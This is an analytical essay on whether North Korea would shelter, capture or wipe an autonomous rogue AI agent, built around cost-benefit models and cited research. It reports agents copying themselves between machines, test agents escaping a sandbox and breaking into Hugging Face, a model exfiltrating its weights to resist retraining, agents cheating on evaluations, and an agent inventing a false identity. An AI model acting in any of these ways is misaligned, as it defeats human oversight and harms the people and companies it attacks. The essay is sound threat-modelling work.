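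Pyongyang would not have to negotiate for such a model. An officer could carry it across the border on a pocket-sized drive, and the developer could not recall it. Engineers could retrain it to refuse fewer requests. They could also run it inside a program such as ARTEX, which supplies the tools and step-by-step planning that turn a model into an agent. The state would keep everything the agent earned.

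Computing power is scarce, so the regime would have to choose which agent gets each server. Let $R_{\text{own}}$ be what the regime's own agent would earn on a server and $R_{\text{guest}}$ what an ownerless agent would earn there. If the running costs are the same and the guest pays a share $s$ of its revenue, hosting brings in more money only when:

$$s\,R_{\text{guest}} > R_{\text{own}}$$

An agent that paid the regime half its earnings would have to earn more than twice as much as a model the regime could download, and one that paid a fifth would have to earn more than five times as much. A few months' lead in general ability would not usually make that much difference.

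An ownerless agent might in some cases be more useful to North Korea than a model it can download. An attempt to break into a well-defended exchange usually either succeeds or gains almost nothing, so a slightly better agent could steal a fortune where the downloaded one failed. The agent might also run on a stolen model that its developer had never released, which could keep it ahead of public models for longer. Even if it were no more intelligent, it could arrive with things no public download includes: customers who trust it, working bank accounts, and identities that have passed checks, which North Korean workers now borrow or forge at some expense.

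The inequality also assumes that the guest needs a North Korean server. If it dealt with the regime at arm's length, paying for its own machines abroad and sending Pyongyang a commission, it would not displace anything, and the regime could accept even a small share.

Open weights could increase the number of ownerless agents, because an agent built on a public model can easily replace a lost copy. But they also make each of these agents less valuable to the regime, which could run the same model itself. An agent that used only public weights and had no money or contacts would have almost nothing to offer.

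### Why people still give the orders

Microsoft's finding that people direct North Korea's AI operations fits the regime's habits. But the hackers may keep people in charge because agents are still risky to use, so the finding doesn't prove that Pyongyang would never tolerate an agent that directs itself. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* reported that attackers in general had only begun to experiment with agents, whose use was still "limited by reliability and operational risk". An agent that falls into a defender's trap can expose months of preparation, so a careful hacker in any country would keep a person in charge of it.

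The quick adoption of ARTEX supports this explanation. Two groups handed it a large part of their technical work within about three months of its release, which they would be unlikely to do if they deeply disliked letting software make decisions. Chinese state groups also set the goal and leave the steps to ARTEX, so the practice is not unique to North Korea.

Most of the evidence that North Korea prefers AI it can command comes from outside the hacking groups. The chatbot's makers screened questions even though the model was a public display that could have done little harm. Kimsuky's offline system also fits a wish for control, but secrecy would explain it equally well. None of these cases involved a reliable, profitable agent that refused orders, so they don't show how strong the preference is.

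People probably still supervise so many of the steps because the tools are limited, and they will supervise less as agents improve. But a hacking unit could let an agent work alone for a month and still decide what it attacks and where the money goes. More autonomous North Korean hacking would by itself show only that the regime's tools had improved. If the groups began to let agents choose their own targets and hold their own funds, that would be real evidence that the regime tolerates independence, but Microsoft has not reported this.

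The regime's officers also have little experience with AI that keeps working outside their control. The tools they are known to use either do what the operator asks or fail at it, and no public account describes a North Korean unit losing control of an agent that then kept working.

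## What tests and incidents show about agents nobody commands

Nobody has publicly identified an AI agent that supports itself for long without a person or company behind it, so Pyongyang may not yet have such an agent to shelter. Agents can already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, and in July 2026 a large group broke into a technology company before their developer noticed. But when people told agents to earn a living, the agents made a few dollars at most.

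### Copying from machine to machine

In 2024 METR looked for barriers that would keep rogue agents rare and found no decisive one. It estimated that agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, now rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so $200 million would rent more than 11,000 of them for a year. METR's researchers disagreed about how large a population of rogue agents could become.

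In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each to set up a working copy of themselves on a second machine. Eleven succeeded, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models did better, with a success rate of 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters and 70 per cent at 123 billion. But the researchers gave the systems access to the second machine, so none had to break into one.

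Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of an agent that relies on a commercial model stops working when the developer turns off the server. This would also be true in Pyongyang, so North Korea could protect an agent from foreign shutdown only if the agent's weights were stored in the country.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues set a harder task, in which their agents had to break into a machine and then install a working model on it. The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials in all, and the table gives some results for the first target.

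| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Their scores measure skill at the task. They could not have moved themselves to North Korea this way. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one trial, after a single prompt with no further help, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

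That trial is good evidence that a chain of copies is possible, but it says little about how often one would succeed. In a more controlled version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt and never refused, it would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries:

$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$$

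An agent outside a laboratory could keep trying, but it would face better defences. In the tests, each target had one simple flaw and no security software, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The target also needed powerful graphics chips, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, one agent would become more than a million in 20 hours, so the supply of suitable machines would limit its spread long before copying time did.

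The agents in these experiments copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations even as agents' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Pan and colleagues did see some systems copy themselves without being told to, after the systems learned during an unrelated task that people meant to shut them down. The researchers set up that situation deliberately, but it is still relevant to North Korea, where an agent would have good reason to expect a shutdown.

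According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worry more about criminals who use agents than about agents that nobody controls. North Korean hackers already belong to the first group, since they use ARTEX under human direction.

### Earning a living

There is much less evidence that agents can pay for the machines they run on. Qu and colleagues noted that researchers lacked comprehensive tests measuring both an agent's revenue and its running costs. They also found that agents could damage their existing skills when trying to improve themselves, which would matter for an agent that had to keep running for years.

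The agents in the longest experiment so far earned very little money. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) let six agents operate on the internet for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. Each had a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers would count an agent as dead if it spent everything. At one stage the first agent used most of its daily allowance waking up every few minutes and going back to sleep. Websites blocked several of the agents' attempts to make money, and the first outside income was $5. People also opened accounts for the agents and fixed their failures.

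The hobbyist agenthustler reports a similar result in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*. After 41 days and more than 200 runs, an agent with full freedom to earn had made $6.74, enough to rent an A100 GPU for three to seven hours.

These experiments were small, and newer models would probably do better. They also involved mostly legal work, whereas North Korea's most profitable earners are thieves. An agent that can break into a company might steal more in a day than an honest one earns in a year. It would then have to launder the money, which even the developer who took $62.5 million from Munchables failed to do. The low earnings are therefore decent evidence that agents cannot yet support themselves through odd jobs, but weak evidence about how much a skilled criminal agent could bring in.

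### Looking for a population

Volunteers have searched the internet for groups of unsupervised agents and found some, although the agents probably had an owner. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced the agents to 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period the first investigation covered. One researcher found that the agents had also been collecting passcodes left exposed online.

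If the agents were OpenAI's, they had an owner that paid for their computing and could turn them off, although it clearly did not control what they were doing. The searchers found them partly because the agents left messages in public. Agents that paid for their own computing and left no public messages would be much harder to find, so the failure to find any does not show that none exist.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). But he expects any that exist to be bad at what they do and to last only a short time without substantial help from people. This is a guess, though Achiam is better placed than most people to make one.

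A haven could give an agent that cannot survive alone the help it needs, but such an agent would bring Pyongyang little money. A successful agent with many copies would hardly need a haven. So the best candidate is perhaps one that is good at theft but has only a few copies and no safe place to run them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models when agents running on them escaped the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. PBS reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they took 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

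Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The company did not consider that a leading AI company might have lost track of its own agents during a test.

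OpenAI did not know either, and the day after the disclosure it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Its staff connected the two events only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. They had found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. An OpenAI address also appeared in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

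Unlike Hugging Face, North Korean officers who found an unexplained agent would have it on their own server and could read its files. But those files might mislead them. OpenAI had told its agents to solve a security test, without mentioning an attack on Hugging Face. An officer who read that instruction could reasonably have concluded that the agents were on an American mission and that the test was a cover story.

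The two companies solved the puzzle by comparing their records. No American company is likely to compare records with the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and the bureau would have little reason to believe a company that offered.

The same confusion could cause trouble for a host. If an agent in Pyongyang broke into a foreign company on its own initiative, investigators would trace the attack to a North Korean machine and almost certainly blame the state's hackers.

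### What a captor would control

The incident is also the best available test of whether those who possess an agent can command it. OpenAI owned the weights, the machines and the electricity supply. A monitoring tool alerted its staff to strange activity on 27 June, and they decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they took a compromised server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

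On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Even a company that knows its systems well can miss keys that one set of agents leaves behind and another can use.

OpenAI stopped them once it understood what had happened. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. Possessing the models let OpenAI shut them down, but it acted late because it did not realise it needed to. North Korean officers would find a shutdown easier, because they would be guarding one room, perhaps with a single server, and could unplug the machine without asking which researchers needed it.

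Turning off a copy is the simplest thing a captor can do. Making it useful is harder, and the captor might be unable to get three of the things that requires.

The agent's other copies might be working for somebody else. They would also be easy to replace. Some agents in Air and colleagues' trials worked out unprompted that they could download the model from a public site instead of copying it across.

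Second, if the captured copy holds the password to one of the agent's accounts, officers can use that account until a copy abroad changes the password. In the *OpenLife* experiment, people set up the accounts and could presumably close them.

The third is what the agent is trying to do, and some of that may be easy to change. Masumori and colleagues built their agents on software that loads text files describing the agent's identity and conduct each time it starts. They removed a clause that discouraged self-preservation, and the agents then revised their own files. A captor could delete those files and write new ones in an afternoon. But if the agent's independence existed only in those files, deleting them would leave the captor with little more than a model it could have downloaded.

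Aims trained into a model's weights are harder to deal with. Air and colleagues note that further training can strip the safety training from an open-weight model, but removing a refusal is easier than creating loyalty. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and the model used both traits to break into another company.

Training can also teach an agent to please whoever scores its work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers in effect train models to convince people that they have solved a problem. In METR's hardest tests, agents routinely tried to cheat, often in elaborate ways. If North Korean engineers rewarded a captured agent for stealing money and gathering useful intelligence, they could check the money against a public ledger but would have much more trouble checking a summary of 10,000 stolen documents.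 The agent might learn to write summaries that officers liked.

An agent might also resist the retraining. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. The researchers first trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In later trials it copied out its own weights 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. This was an older model in a staged situation, so the same rates would not apply to a server in Pyongyang, but a captured agent would face retraining for harmful work. Officers could keep the weights in the building by disconnecting the agent first. Before reconnecting it, they would have to judge whether its aims had changed or it had merely learned to hide them.

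### From the laboratory to Pyongyang

Laboratory tests are fairly good at reproducing mistakes that agents have already made. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, then builds a second version of the incident that is identical except that the suspected cause is removed. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of 108 replications. Agents running on five current models still made the original mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, but rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was absent.

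In most of the incidents that did real harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job. A warning that named the hazard and its consequences reduced the harm for all five models. A North Korean host might therefore have more trouble with mistakes than with rebellion, and could prevent some of them by explaining the local dangers. It would have to explain a lot, because a model trained on the open internet has probably seen few examples of a technician being sent to a labour camp because of a chatbot's answer.

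Tests are much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave under threat, because agents often suspect they are being tested. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two agents in a simulated world, each told to earn money or die. Neither earned anything, and both soon wrote that their surroundings were probably a simulation. In another run, the experimenter added a line saying that everything was real, and that agent became suspicious too. Of the first two agents, one kept reminding itself to obey the law. The other, which had a hundred times the budget, invented a name, a date of birth and an American address to get work. Two runs are far too few to show whether the budget caused the difference.

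A real server in Pyongyang might look just as artificial to an agent, with its filtered connection, strange rules and people threatening to delete the agent. If the agent decided that this was another test, it might take risks it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real. OpenAI's agents were in a test, after all, when they broke into a real company.

A laboratory could imitate the threats and the poor connection much more easily than the behavior of the officers, who might give the agent contradictory orders, hide its failures from their superiors, or be purged before the work was finished.

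## Whether the regime would host, capture or suppress such an agent

If officials in Pyongyang found an ownerless agent on a state server and reported it, the regime would probably disconnect the machine and then try to capture the agent. It would suppress an agent that looked too dangerous or too worthless to keep. The regime is unlikely to knowingly host one for a year or more, with a chance of perhaps one in twenty as a rough judgement. It is more likely that a unit would shelter the agent without Kim Jong Un's knowledge, because it was short of money or afraid of punishment.

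### What each response would be worth

A simple model helps to separate the considerations. Hosting the agent for a year is worth

$$H = sR - pL - E$$

to the regime. Here $R$ is what the agent earns in a year, $s$ is the regime's share, $p$ is the yearly chance that the agent does the regime serious harm, $L$ is the cost of that harm, and $E$ is the cost of any foreign punishment for sheltering it. Capture is worth

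$$C = qR - K$$

where $q$ is the chance that the captured copy obeys and earns, and $K$ is the yearly cost of holding and retraining it. Suppression brings in nothing. The regime can also run its own tool, an open-weight model under orders.

These figures are invented. Suppose the agent earns $100 million a year and the regime takes 30 per cent, or $30 million. Hosting also carries a 5 per cent chance of a $200 million loss, which costs $10 million on average, and foreign punishment costs another $5 million, so hosting is worth $15 million. If a captured copy has a 40 per cent chance of obeying, its expected earnings are $40 million. Holding it costs $10 million, so capture is worth $30 million. The regime's own tool nets $20 million.

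Hosting beats suppression as long as the yearly chance of serious harm stays below the break-even point:

$$p < \frac{sR - E}{L} = \frac{30 - 5}{200} = 12.5\%$$

If the guest would take machines away from the regime's own tool, hosting has to bring in at least $20 million, and the break-even chance drops to 2.5 per cent. Hosting cannot beat capture in this example, because even a perfectly safe guest would bring in only $25 million, compared with $30 million from a captive.

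| Invented case (values in millions of dollars a year) | Host | Capture | Own tool | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15 | 30 | 20 | Capture |
| A captured copy has only a 20% chance of obeying | 15 | 10 | 20 | Own tool |
| 20% chance of obeying, and the guest is perfectly safe | 25 | 10 | 20 | Host |
| 20% chance of obeying, and the agent earns $200 million | 45 | 30 | 20 | Host |
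| Starting numbers, but a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss | −75 | 30 | 20 | Capture |

So hosting can be the regime's best choice, but only if the agent earns far more than the regime's own tool and would be of little use if captured, perhaps because its customers, accounts and wallet keys are all abroad.

The comparison with the tool matters only if machines are scarce. One server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the regime could probably run both. But the agent might cost the hackers money even from a separate server. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI loose in the world could copy North Korea's methods of stealing cryptocurrency. The agent would then rob the same exchanges as the hackers, and each exchange it robbed would tighten security. $R$ should include only money that the hackers would not have stolen anyway.

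A payment of $30 million would also be small for this regime, about 0.4 per cent of what its hackers stole in the first ten months of 2026. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that the North has sent around 200,000 workers to China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026). If those workers bring in the $450 million to $800 million a year that the sanctions monitors estimated for 2025, each earns the state $2,250 to $4,000 a year. Pyongyang could match the agent's payment by sending roughly 7,500 to 13,000 more people, whom it already knows how to control. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different bodies and years.

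### Who would punish a host

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rival powers might act against an AI project that could give one great power dominance over the others, escalating from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The United States is unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a single agent that steals, and it has few sanctions left to add. A cyberattack on North Korea's limited internet links would be easier and more likely.

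China could do far more damage. North Korea depends on it for trade and for one of its two known connections to the internet. In 2010 China was also giving it about 50,000 tons of oil a month, according to *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010). Kim can order his own hackers to leave Chinese banks alone. An agent he was genuinely hosting could refuse such a request, and Beijing would blame Kim if it stole from those banks. $E$ would then be much higher than $5 million.

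### When the possible loss is the regime itself

The answer changes if serious harm means the fall of the regime. If Kim values its survival at $100 billion, about three and a half years of the country's output, the break-even chance drops from 12.5 per cent to 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000 a year. Nobody could distinguish that risk from one in 400, which would mean an expected loss of $250 million a year.

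The same danger makes capture look worse than it does in the table. If a captured agent carried a tenth of the 0.1 per cent risk in the last row, it would cost the regime another $10 million a year on average, and capture would be no better than using the regime's own tool.

Whether a program on one server could threaten a government with more than a million soldiers depends partly on how that government stays in power. Byman and Lind attribute the regime's survival to six tools: restrictive social policies, control of ideas and information, force, favours for the elite, the manipulation of foreign governments, and institutions designed to prevent coups. They were writing about Kim Jong Il, but most of the system they describe has survived him. Several security agencies watch the elite and one another, and each reports to the leader through a different superior. Officers have few safe ways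 to talk to colleagues in other units. Favoured families get posts in trading companies, which give them access to foreign currency, and the leader can take those posts away.

An ownerless agent on a state network could weaken several of these controls. It could carry messages between officers who would never dare to meet, and hold money that Kim had not handed out and could not take back. Accepting payment from a disloyal general would be enough to make it dangerous, even if it had no ambitions of its own.

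The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that an algorithmic takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and that it could happen more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. In his view, all that is missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. His argument fits North Korea well in one respect, because an agent there would have to win over one man instead of a parliament, courts and voters. That is a good reason for a dictator to fear AI, but it isn't evidence that Kim does. An agent that paid on time for two years might earn the trust that Harari worries about.

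Kim could also misjudge the danger, so even a regime that cares a great deal about control could host an agent by mistake. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocrats already struggle to learn how their policies are working, and that machine learning can make this worse by reflecting a leader's prejudices back at him. Its examples come mostly from China and concern AI that helps to govern, so they bear on this case only indirectly. But Kim would learn about the agent from the agent itself and from officers who profited from it, and both would have reason to make $p$ sound small.

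*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that authoritarian states will find autonomous agents impossible to punish because nobody can jail an agent or appeal to its fears. That claim seems too strong for a copy on a server that officers control, though it holds for copies abroad.

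### A regime that gambles

The regime's foreign policy is the best evidence against this picture of caution. Byman and Lind list North Korea's provocations, including holding the crew of an American ship hostage in 1968, killing members of South Korea's cabinet in Burma in 1983, blowing up a Korean airliner in 1987 and selling nuclear technology to Syria. Any of these could have started a war that the regime would probably have lost. Leaders who put survival above everything else would not have taken such risks. Kim has not become more cautious about weapons either. In November 2026 he inspected warhead designs and recommitted himself to building nuclear arms (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*).

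But most of these gambles involved danger from abroad. Byman and Lind argue that foreign threats help the regime stir up nationalism, and that nuclear weapons help keep the army loyal as well as deterring enemies. They also estimate that the regime has used its nuclear programme to extract more than $6 billion in aid since the late 1990s. So the risks it took abroad often strengthened the Kim family at home, at least once the immediate danger had passed. Hosting an agent would do the opposite, because it would create a new danger inside the country, even though it would also bring in some foreign money.

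The regime takes much less risk at home. Chung (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un demands ideological control to guard youth against 'impure ideas'* that, in the same week as the visit to the nuclear facilities, Kim sent a letter telling local party officials to tighten ideological control over young people and ordinary citizens. Byman and Lind consider the regime rational and deterrable. A rational ruler could, without contradiction, accept a high risk of foreign anger but almost no risk of an independent power in Pyongyang.

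### Two promises that nobody could rely on

Even if Kim wanted to host an agent and the agent wanted to come, they would have trouble making a deal because no court could enforce their promises. The regime would have to promise not to seize the agent once North Korean engineers understood how it worked. The agent would have to promise not to leave with the money or turn on the regime.

A deal can still hold if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. With the starting numbers, the regime does at least as well by hosting as by seizing the agent when:

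$$25 - 200p \geq 100q - 10 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 100q + 200p \leq 35$$

If a captured copy has a 40 per cent chance of obeying, the regime gains by seizing the agent even when the agent poses no danger. The agent could protect itself by keeping its keys, customers and most useful files abroad. If that cut the chance of a captured copy obeying to 10 per cent, the regime would keep its word as long as the chance of serious harm was no more than 12.5 per cent.

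But the agent can protect itself only through precautions like these, which would also make it more dangerous to its host. Because most of what it needed would be abroad, it could leave at any time, and its other copies could sell whatever it had learned in Pyongyang. If the precautions raised the yearly chance of serious harm from 5 to 15 per cent, the left side of the condition would come to 40, and the regime would again do better by seizing the agent.

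Expectations make this worse, because each side has a reason to act before the other does. Pyongyang in effect seized Orascom's phone network after about six years. An agent that expected to be seized in its third year would plan to leave in the second, and officers who guessed this would seize it in the first. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* describes how Pyongyang discredits its emigrants and deters them from working against it. The regime could try to discredit a copy of the agent abroad, but could do little else to it.

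Foreign launderers face the same problem but have worked with the regime for years, because each side wants the next payment. Hosting could start the same way, and probably only that way, with one old server, one dull job and a small weekly payment, and it could grow if both sides kept to the deal. It would work less well than laundering, because an agent whose host turned on it would lose the whole local copy at once, whereas a cheated broker loses one shipment of coins. Officers would also gradually learn how to run that copy without the agent's consent.

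### An agent that might be a spy

Officers could never rule out that the agent secretly belonged to a foreign intelligence service, and good behaviour would not reassure them much. Suppose they begin by thinking there is a one-in-five chance that the agent is a foreign operation. It then pays its share punctually for a year. Suppose a real ownerless agent would manage this 80 per cent of the time, because agents are unreliable, while one with a team of American specialists behind it would manage it 95 per cent of the time. The officers should now put the chance of a foreign operation at

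$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 23\%$$

With these invented numbers, a perfect record makes the agent slightly more suspect. If a foreign operation had an even chance of doing serious harm in any year, this danger alone would raise $p$ above 11 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent at which hosting stops being worthwhile.

The officer in charge would have more to fear than the regime as a whole would. If the agent turned out to be American, he would have given an enemy program electricity and a network connection and hidden it for months. A rival could accuse him of this without any proof, and he would have no way to clear himself.

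Suspicion is therefore a strong argument for arm's-length dealing, on the terms that the regime already accepts with launderers who could be informers.

Capturing the agent carelessly would also be risky. An intelligence service might want the Reconnaissance General Bureau to seize its program, because the officers would then carry it into their own laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as an example of covert sabotage, and North Korean engineers would certainly know about it. They could study a captured agent on an isolated computer, but it could not earn money there.

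### Why capture is likelier than suppression

Capture suits the regime's habits and institutions. The regime has units that can reverse-engineer software, and Kim has no objection to AI itself. Reddy (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* that Kim toured munitions factories in September 2026 and called for AI and automation in weapons.

Rivalry between agencies might speed up the agent's capture. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that a government gains nothing by declaring itself the owner of an AI that nobody controls, because it has no control until somebody secures the AI. Such a declaration could even delay this by removing the competition to secure it. In Pyongyang, the secret police and the Reconnaissance General Bureau would probably compete for the credit regardless of the law. One of them could also wipe the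 server to keep the AI from the other.

If the regime captured the agent, it might end up with a useless copy, or with one that only pretended to obey. Even OpenAI, which owned the models and machines behind the Hugging Face break-in, didn't realise for days what its agents had done. But a captor can choose work that makes pretending difficult. Officers could have the agent look for flaws in common software on a disconnected machine, then test each proposed attack on a second one to see whether it works. If the agent ran on an unreleased model, the weights alone would be valuable, and Pyongyang might offer a copy to Russia, which it has already supplied with millions of artillery shells.

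With the starting numbers, capture is better than nothing if the copy has more than a 10 per cent chance of obeying. If the copy would compete for machines with the regime's own tool, capture is the better choice only when that chance is above 30 per cent. A copy of an ordinary open-weight model with a few instruction files would not be worth the trouble, and officers would probably wipe it.

Suppression is the safest response for officials who don't understand what they have found. If a manager wipes the disk and reports the incident, he has nothing left to explain and doesn't have to show that he is keeping a copy for the state. Suppression would also be likely if the agent had been talking to ordinary North Koreans. It gives up a small amount of money and leaves the copies abroad untouched, but those were already out of reach.

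Officials could combine capture and suppression by unplugging the machine, arresting whoever had let the agent in, and sending a sealed copy of the disk to a laboratory. They could then choose between the two later without having to trust the agent in the meantime, which is the main reason for ranking capture first.

### Shelter without a decision by Kim

The discussion so far has treated the regime as a single decision-maker. But the agent would first deal with managers who have quotas to meet, and their incentives differ from Kim's.

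A hacking unit might owe $10 million for the year and have earned only $7 million by November. If an agent on one of its servers offers the missing $3 million, the manager can report the money as his own team's work, because stolen coins look the same whoever stole them and his superiors would rather have the money than ask about it. His main concern is the chance of discovery, because he fears for his own life and his family's. Byman and Lind describe how the regime may punish a whole family for one member's disloyalty. But he might accept the risk if he expects to lose his post for missing the quota anyway.

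He could not share the secret widely. Byman and Lind quote the observation that two North Koreans who trust each other may discuss sensitive matters, but that nothing can be said once a third joins them. Someone has to maintain the server, somebody else reads the network logs, and the security agencies have informers in most workplaces. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5 per cent a month. The chance of discovery within a year is then:

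$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Half of such arrangements would end within about 14 months. That is short for a haven, but long enough for an agent that needed a safe machine from which to earn money and copy itself elsewhere.

The regime is even more likely to host such an agent without any bargain. A unit might launch its own agent, give it a wallet and a broad goal, and later find that it no longer responds to instructions. To report this, the manager would have to admit that he had lost control of a state asset, so he might say nothing, especially if money were still arriving. Farrell and colleagues recall that officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who warned of a new disease in late 2019, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. North Korean officials have even more reason to hide bad news than those in Wuhan did.

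Neither case makes North Korea a haven, because the government doesn't know about the agent. Foreign governments would probably blame Kim anyway, and if they protested publicly, he might learn about the agent from the protest.

### What would change the ranking

A cash crisis would make every extra dollar more valuable to Kim, whether it came from a hosted agent, a captured one or the regime's own tool. It would favour hosting mainly if he needed the money too soon to wait for engineers to capture the agent or build a tool. General poverty would probably not change the regime's mind, since Byman and Lind show that it protected its core supporters during the famine of the 1990s and let the people it trusted least go hungry. A shortage of the foreign currency it uses to pay the elite might, but there is no sign of one now, given the billions it has stolen in cryptocurrency and its continuing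 arms sales to Russia.

A succession struggle would change more. South Korean intelligence said in April 2026 that Kim Jong Un's daughter, Ju Ae, appeared to be next in line. She is about 13. In ABC News' *‘Like gods reigning over humans’* (2026), eight of 11 defectors expected her to succeed him, while the others thought the North too patriarchal to accept her. Byman and Lind warned in 2010 that if Kim Jong Il died suddenly, before preparing an heir, the elite might split and the security forces might not know whom to obey. He died the following year, and his son took over without any known public resistance. The warning may have been too pessimistic, or Kim Jong Il's hurried preparations may have been enough.

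If the elite split over a teenage heir, each faction would need money that the others could not see, and nobody would have the authority to order every agency to hand over an agent. A general who expected his rivals to shoot him within months would care little about what the agent might do to the regime in five years, so $L$ in the model would be close to zero for him. Factions would still prefer to capture the agent, but they would have less time to do it and more reason to accept an offer of immediate cash.

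A far more capable agent would earn more and probably be harder to retrain, which favours hosting over capture, but it would also be more dangerous. Suppose it earned $1 billion a year and posed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk to a regime worth $100 billion. If the regime again took 30 per cent of the earnings and lost $5 million to foreign punishment, hosting would bring in a net $195 million. At a 1 per cent risk, it would lose $705 million. The decision would therefore depend on the size of the risk, which neither Kim nor anyone else could estimate to within a factor of ten.

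The strongest case for hosting is that such an agent might also offer to improve North Korea's warheads or missiles. This would tempt Kim more than any share of earnings, because the regime has accepted famine, sanctions and the threat of war for the sake of its weapons. But he would have to show his most secret designs to a program of unknown origin, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted to see those designs would have its agent make the same offer.

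## What this means for models of states as refuges for rogue AI

If North Korea would probably seize an ownerless agent, models that count every hostile government as a refuge overstate how many places would shelter such an agent. They may not overstate the danger as much, because nobody outside North Korea could delete a copy held by its hackers.

### From company charters to rogue AI

An early version of the refuge idea came from company law. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could put a program in charge of a limited liability company and then withdraw, leaving no human in control. LoPucki (2018) warned in *Algorithmic Entities* that such a program could escape any government that disliked it by forming a new company abroad, copying itself there and dissolving the old one. In some places, forming a company took an hour and cost $70.

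Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quoted this argument at length for readers interested in AI safety, and doubted that enough countries would ever change their laws to prevent what it describes. Bayern, who favours such companies, similarly told critics that his legal techniques would probably need to work in only one jurisdiction.

LoPucki's own example has ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning companies run by programs. A program with a copy in all ten could expect one copy to survive. That is an average, and the chance that at least one survives is lower than it sounds:

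$$10 \times 0.1 = 1 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The 65 per cent figure also depends on each government deciding independently. If they copied one another, so that either all ten banned the companies or none did, the average number of survivors would still be one, but the chance of any survivor would be only 10 per cent. A model of refuges therefore needs to account for how alike the uncooperative states are, as well as their number.

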